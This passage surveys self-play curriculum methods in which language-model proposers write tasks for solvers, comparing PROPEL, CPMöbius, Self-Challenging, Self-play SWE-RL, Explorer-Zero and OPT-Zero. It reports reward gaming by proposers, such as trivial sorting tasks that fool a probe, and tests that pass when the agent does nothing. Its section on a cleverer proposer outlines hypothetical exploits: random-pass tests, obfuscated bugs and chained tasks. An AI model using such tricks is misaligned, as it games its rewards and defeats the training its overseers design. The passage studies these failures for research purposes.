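Sundaram and colleagues also saw copying. In early experiments, SOAR's teacher often collapsed into repeating any example questions in its prompt, so they removed the examples. Self-Guided Self-Play, however, benefits from showing its proposer existing problems. These are problems the solver has never solved, whereas CompassPlay's seeds are theorems the solver can already prove. Self-Guided Self-Play's proposer therefore has less to gain from copying, because an exact copy would usually remain unsolved and earn no reward.

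### Predicting a task's value from activations

Even counting successes is too slow for some tasks. An agent repairing a bug in a large code repository can take tens of minutes per attempt. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, replace the solver with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Their method, PROPEL, has three stages:

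1. A proposer writes a pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each one, usually eight times. Tasks it solves one to three times count as useful.
2. A frozen copy of the original proposer reads each task, and the probe learns to predict from its activations whether the task is useful.
3. The proposer trains with the probe's score as its reward, without running the solver. Invalid tasks receive a fixed penalty.

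Because the copy is frozen, the proposer can't change the activations directly and can raise its score only by changing the task. The probe predicts only whether the solve rate falls in the chosen range, so it provides a solve-rate reward that takes less compute but doesn't measure progress.

The probes were right only 59% to 66% of the time on balanced data, where guessing would score 50%. Even so, training the proposer on their scores raised the share of coding tasks in the useful range from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver. Training the proposer on the real solver's results brought the share to only 14.0% and used 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 to build the probe's dataset. This may be because the probe gives each task a graded score, while the direct reward was a noisy yes or no.

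The proposer also came to favour a pattern that the probe scored highly. Before training, the most common topic made up about 32% of its coding tasks, and afterwards about 74% involved sorting. One task sorts a list, calculates a running total at each position and returns the last total, which is the sum of the list. The sorting doesn't affect the answer, but the task counted as useful because the solver got it right in two of eight attempts.

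Rewarding the lower of two probes' scores reduced the largest topic's share of tasks only to 69%. A more targeted remedy was to train a second probe on tasks the first had scored too high, and again reward the lower score. In a single run of this remedy, the largest topic made up 32% of tasks, the same share as before training, and 15.3% of tasks were in the useful range.

Used alone, the second probe produced the easy curriculum that these rewards are supposed to prevent. The proposer switched to simple text manipulation, and the solver got 88.6% of the proposer's tasks right on every attempt. The probe had learned to detect what tasks should avoid, and trivial tasks didn't contain it.

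In bug-writing, the share of useful tasks in unfamiliar repositories rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, but the share the solver never fixed also rose, from 18% to 61%. The results show that the proposer can aim at a range of solve rates, but Wolf and colleagues do not report training a solver on the new tasks, so the results do not show whether those tasks teach more. The probe would also become outdated as the solver improved.

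### Rewarding a coach for competition scores

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CPMöbius*, measure real improvement with one training run instead of SOAR's 16 per step. A *coach* writes 16 maths tasks, and a *player* answers each one 16 times and trains on its majority answers. The system then measures the change Δ in the player's accuracy on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition. Each task earns the coach

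reward = m × Δ

where m is the share of the player's answers that match the majority. The system rejects tasks with m below 0.2 or above 0.8.

All 16 tasks share the same Δ, so the reward doesn't show which of them helped. Their rewards differ only by agreement, m, which favours easier tasks when accuracy rises. With Δ = 0.02, a task with m = 0.8 gets a reward of 0.016 and one with m = 0.2 gets 0.004. When accuracy falls, the easier task loses more. Without the filter, the highest reward in a successful round would go to a task that the player always answers the same way, from which it learns nothing.

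A single Δ is also very noisy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter player, AMC accuracy rose by 5.4 points over 60 updates, an average of 0.09 per update. Random variation between two evaluations could easily hide a change that small.

The player's average over six benchmarks nevertheless rose from 23.3 to 28.8, compared with 27.1 for R-Zero. Removing one part at a time shows how much of the gain depended on each:

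| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.3 |
| Full system | 28.8 |
| Coach does not learn | 25.3 |
| No difficulty filter | 24.9 |
| Coach starts without preparatory training | 23.7 |

The preparatory training used 4,000 existing problems, and almost all of the gain disappeared without it. Li and colleagues call the method data-free because they do not count this stage or the AMC answers used to compute Δ. When trained for the same number of steps as R-Zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter player scored 26.9, slightly below R-Zero's 27.1, while two larger players still scored higher than R-Zero.

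Training the coach helped in this test, but it is unclear whether the measured improvement was the reason. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other benchmarks in place of the AMC, using two players for each. If the reward worked as intended, the score on the benchmark that determined it should have risen first. That score fell in two of the four runs, even though the average over all six benchmarks rose in all four.

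### Cost, noise and the reference problems

The methods differ mainly in what they spend to score a task and how precisely they can assign credit:

| Method | Work needed for the reward | Credit assignment | Outside material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | 16 short training runs per step | One score per 64 questions | 359 or 714 hard problems with answers |
| CompassPlay, coding | A gradient for each eligible task; steps take about 37% longer | One score per task | 32 problems with worked solutions |
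| CompassPlay, theorems | Gradients for each conjecture and its seed | One score per task | 3,323 theorem statements, without proofs |
| PROPEL | Solver attempts before training, then one pass through a frozen model per task | One score per task | Example tasks or code repositories |
| CPMöbius | An evaluation after each update | One Δ per 16 tasks | Competition problems with answers, and 4,000 preparatory problems |

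SOAR measures the solver's improvement directly, but this requires many training runs and gives coarse rewards. CompassPlay's scores take less compute and are more specific, but they are based on a hypothetical small training step on a worked solution, whereas the solver actually learns by reinforcement from its own attempts. Computing both gradients from the reinforcement objective instead increased the compute for a run from 93 to 161 GPU-hours and gave worse results.

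The difficulty of the outside problems used to measure accuracy also matters. Li and colleagues chose the AMC because scores on an easier test would soon stop improving and a harder one would give sparse, noisy feedback. SOAR can use problems the student has never solved only because some trained copies begin to solve a few of them. If none did, every set would earn zero reward, which is the second weakness that *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* describes. CompassPlay's reference loss can fall before the solver gets any reference problem right, because a worked solution can become more probable long before the solver produces it. But this loss requires a complete solution, which someone must supply or the solver must already have found.

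## Proposers that must also write the success test

When a proposer writes a Python program as a task, running the program can produce the right answer. A request such as "exchange the blue shirt in my last order for a red one" can't be checked this way, because an agent fulfils it by changing a shop's database, and a test has to define which changes count as success. When agents train on self-made tasks of this kind, the proposer often supplies the goal, the starting state and the test.

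That gives the proposer three new ways to produce a bad task. These invented examples come from an online shop:

| Flaw | Instruction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything passes | Cancel order 17 | Order 17 is in the database | The solver passes by doing nothing |
| Nothing passes | Return order 99 | Order 99 has the status "returned" | Order 99 does not exist, so every attempt fails |
| The test misses the goal | Exchange the blue shirt for a red one | The shop has taken back the blue shirt | A solver that returns the shirt for a refund passes |

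A solve-rate reward already discourages tests that every attempt or no attempt passes, but it cannot filter out tests that don't match the task's goal, because such tests can have any solve rate. Training on the shirt task would also teach the solver to issue refunds when customers ask for exchanges.

*VerifierBench* (2026) evaluates test-writing as a separate skill. An agent writes a program that checks solutions to a task, and the benchmark runs the program on hidden cases, some that should pass and some that should fail. Much like a proposer in self-play, the agent can try the program on solutions it has made up but has no other evidence that it works.

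### Checking a test against examples

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, made such examples part of the task. Their proposer tries out the available tools and then writes four things:

1. an instruction
2. a test, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure
3. an example solution, which should pass
4. three failure cases, which should not

Everything except the instruction is code, so a program can do the filtering. Few tasks from Llama-3.1-8B survived:

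| Requirement | Share of tasks that survive |
|---|---|
| The test runs | 47.7% |
| It also accepts the example solution | 9.5% |
| It also rejects the failure cases | 5.2% |

One of the researchers then labelled 50 solver attempts by hand for each version of the filter. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks, but it increased the share of wrong attempts that passed. Some of the remaining tests passed even when the agent did nothing.

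This is a selection effect, because a faulty example solution passes a test that accepts everything but fails a sound one. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 tests accept everything, and the proposer writes a correct solution for 160 of the other 950. The filter keeps 210 tasks, and the share of worthless tests rises from 5% to 24%. The proposer here is a fixed model that receives no reward, but the filter still favours easy tests, much as a badly chosen reward would.

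With the failure cases added, no wrong attempt passed in the sample of 50, though the true rate could still be up to about 6%. Many impossible tasks remained, mostly because the instruction left something out. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't specify which order. The example solution still passes because the proposer uses the same order in the solution and the test.

The solver trained on 800 filtered tasks and learned only from attempts that passed. The comparison is with PAE, an earlier method that writes tasks from the tools' documentation and has the model itself judge success:

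| Environment | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

Web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the average gain. Another experiment suggests that the tests mattered. A 70-billion-parameter teacher supplied the attempts, and the student learned from all of them, whether or not they passed. PAE then reached 30.1% and Self-Challenging 32.2%, a gap of about 2 points, compared with nearly 11 when the tests determined which attempts the student learned from.

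### Planting bugs in working software

In Self-play SWE-RL, the bug-planting system of Wei and colleagues, much of the test comes from existing software. The proposer explores a working code repository, finds out how to run its tests and submits five files:

- a patch that introduces the bug
- a patch that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it
- a list of the test files to use
- a script that runs the tests
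- a program that reads the results

The solver receives the buggy code and the missing tests, which specify what the repaired code must do. It gets no written description of the bug.

The original code serves as an example solution and the buggy code as a failure case. The main validity checks use both:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The chosen tests come from the original repository and pass on the original code | A test that nothing passes |
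| A minimum number of them fail once the bug is in place | A test that the solver passes by doing nothing |
| Some failing tests pass after the weakening patch | A bug that the remaining tests still fully reveal |
| Restoring any one changed file makes at least one failing test pass | Changes that have nothing to do with the bug |

The system also guards against cheating by the solver. It restores the original test files before grading a repair and deletes the repository's history, where the solver could otherwise look up the missing code.

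The proposer's full reward has three cases:

- −1 if the bug fails a validity check
- −0.8 if the bug is valid but s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

A valid bug with a useless solve rate therefore earns slightly more than an invalid one, which rewards the proposer for passing the checks even before it can estimate difficulty.

A bug can pass the checks and still be of little use for training the solver. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. Instructions to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing them with instructions to undo past changes from the repository's history worked best.

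Self-play raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout the run, the model stayed ahead of one trained on human-written issues and tests. The solve rate contributed almost nothing to these gains, since a proposer that earned 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one did nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal for the proposer to learn what makes a bug hard. The benefit seems to have come mostly from the real code, the instructions and the validity checks.

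### What a cleverer proposer could do

Wei and colleagues also describe strategies that would earn a capable proposer the highest reward while teaching the solver nothing. They present these strategies as theoretical and do not report seeing them in training.

The simplest way for a proposer to exploit this setup is to write a test that draws a random number and passes a fifth of the time. The solve rate then stays near the proposer's target, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to be repeatable would not prevent this, because the test could calculate its "random" number from the text of the solver's code and make an exception for the original code. Using existing tests prevents the most direct version, but the proposer could still make the program itself fail at random and obfuscate the code so thoroughly that the solver cannot find the cause.

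A proposer can also limit what the solver learns while setting only valid tasks. It only has to find one feature that controls difficulty, such as the length of the numbers in a multiplication, and increase it whenever the solver improves. Or it can chain problems together. If the solver gets each part right 80% of the time, it solves a chain of six independent parts 26% of the time. Once it reaches 90% on each part, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to about 25%. The proposer's reward stays close to its peak while the solver practises only one kind of problem.

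Wei and colleagues therefore advise against training the proposer long enough for it to find its best strategy. They recommend basing its tasks on large and varied real data and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. Wolf and colleagues give their bug-writing proposer fewer ways to cheat by not letting it change the tests. A bug counts only if the repository's unmodified tests still run and at least one that used to pass now fails.

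### Saving a result instead of writing a test

*Explorer-Zero* avoids written tests by having the proposer perform the task first, as in Alice and Bob. The proposer explores the environment, declares a goal, carries it out and writes the final instruction. The system saves the changes the proposer made, then starts the solver from the proposer's initial state and counts an attempt as a success if it ends with matching changes.

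The goal is then reachable, but the instruction can still be incomplete. Suppose the proposer bought two litres of milk and wrote only "buy milk". A solver that bought one litre would fail the task. The filter checks that everything named in the instruction appeared during the proposer's attempt, but not that the instruction includes everything required for success.

The proposer can also mark *subtasks* as it goes, and the system saves the state at each one. A solver scores 1 if it completes the whole task, and otherwise scores the fraction of subtasks it completed.

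The paper compares this with a one-shot proposer, which writes a task from a description of the environment without exploring. That leaves no saved result to compare with, so the target is the final state that the solver's attempts most often reach. The paper's adaptation of R-Zero uses the same kind of vote but lets its proposer explore, which helps to separate the two changes. ScienceWorld simulates science experiments in text, and AppWorld simulates everyday apps that an agent controls through code:

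| Version | Proposer explores | Target state | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| One-shot proposer | No | Solver's most common result | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| R-Zero adaptation | Yes | Solver's most common result | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Interactive proposer | Yes | Proposer's result | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| Interactive proposer with subtasks | Yes | Proposer's result | 42.9% | 59.7% |

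Exploration seems to explain nearly all of the interactive proposer's lead over the one-shot version. Replacing the solver's vote with the proposer's own result made no clear difference, although the R-Zero adaptation may differ in other ways. Adding subtasks raised scores by 18 points on ScienceWorld and 14 on AppWorld. The final AppWorld score is close to the 62.7% the same model reached when trained on human-written tasks, and well above the 51.9% from the paper's version of Self-Challenging.

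Subtasks help most when every attempt fails, when the solver would normally have nothing to learn from. If 90% of failed attempts complete no subtask and 10% complete one, all 16 attempts in a failed group get the same reward only about 19% of the time. On AppWorld, the share of attempts with no reward ended near 22% with subtasks and 39% without them.

They also create a loophole, because an attempt that fails the task but completes every subtask still earns the full reward of 1. In one of the paper's examples, the proposer creates a Spotify playlist and adds four songs, but the three subtasks are logging in, looking through the user's music and creating the playlist. By the published formula, a solver that completed these three and stopped would earn the full reward for an empty playlist. The proposer's instructions exclude setup steps such as logging in, but the login subtask passed the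 filter.

The proposer's own reward for a valid task is a sum:

1 − |2s − 1| + 0.3 × subtasks + 0.3 × kinds of action

Because the reward is a sum, a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. A task that the solver always completes, with three subtasks and four kinds of action, earns 2.1, while a task of ideal difficulty with no subtasks and three kinds of action earns 1.9. In practice, the proposer does not seem to have padded its tasks, since a larger share of its actions contributed to the final goal when it earned rewards for subtasks than when it did not.

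### Multiplying the terms

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* prevents such trade-offs by multiplying, as Self-Guided Self-Play does. The proposer in its system, OPT-Zero, writes an optimisation problem as a story, together with a mathematical formulation and code that solves it. It earns

validity × correctness × structure

Validity is 1 if Gurobi, a standard optimisation program, can solve the formulation, and 0 if not. Correctness is 1 if the proposer's code finds the same optimal value, and 0.3 if not. Structure ranges from 0.2 to 1 and depends on the number of variables and distinct constraints and on how closely shared variables link the constraints. A solvable formulation with a structure score of 0.9 earns 0.9 with correct code and 0.27 with incorrect code.

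The size that earns full marks changes during training. After each round, the system moves this target towards the median size of the problems that the solver got right in more than a quarter and at most three-quarters of its attempts. Solve rates thus affect the reward only indirectly, and the solver does not have to attempt every proposal while the proposer trains.

In one test, the researchers replaced the product with a binary reward, which gave 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for anything else:

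| Version | Average of six benchmarks | Share of all 1,492 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| Binary proposer reward | 76.7% | 86.9% |
| Proposer not trained | 75.1% | 84.3% |

Training the proposer added 6.5 points to the benchmark average with the full reward and only 1.6 with the binary reward. The binary reward probably encouraged simpler problems, because it is the same for a two-variable exercise as for a large, tightly linked problem, and the exercise is easier to get right. However, the paper reports only the test scores for this version.

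In Self-play SWE-RL, by contrast, rewarding validity alone barely reduced performance. This may be because real repositories and detailed instructions already made its bugs fairly complex, while OPT-Zero's proposer has to create everything from scratch.

The paper also reports that its reward did better on all six benchmarks than one based on solve rates. But the training algorithm differed too, and the solve-rate version averaged 69.8%, less than the system with an untrained proposer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about solve-rate rewards in general.

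OPT-Zero checks the formulation and the code against each other, but it does not directly check the story, which is all the solver sees. A mismatch between story and formulation could account for some of the verified problems that the solver never solved.

The structure score has a weakness too, because it counts constraints that don't affect the answer. In a problem from the last round, a startup must choose projects from nine categories at the lowest cost, subject to ten constraints. Three of these each require at least one project from a different group of three categories, and the other seven set upper limits. Taking one project from the cheapest category in each group costs 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and stays within every limit, so the limits don't change the answer. Because the test compares only the optimal value, a solver could leave out all seven limits and still pass.
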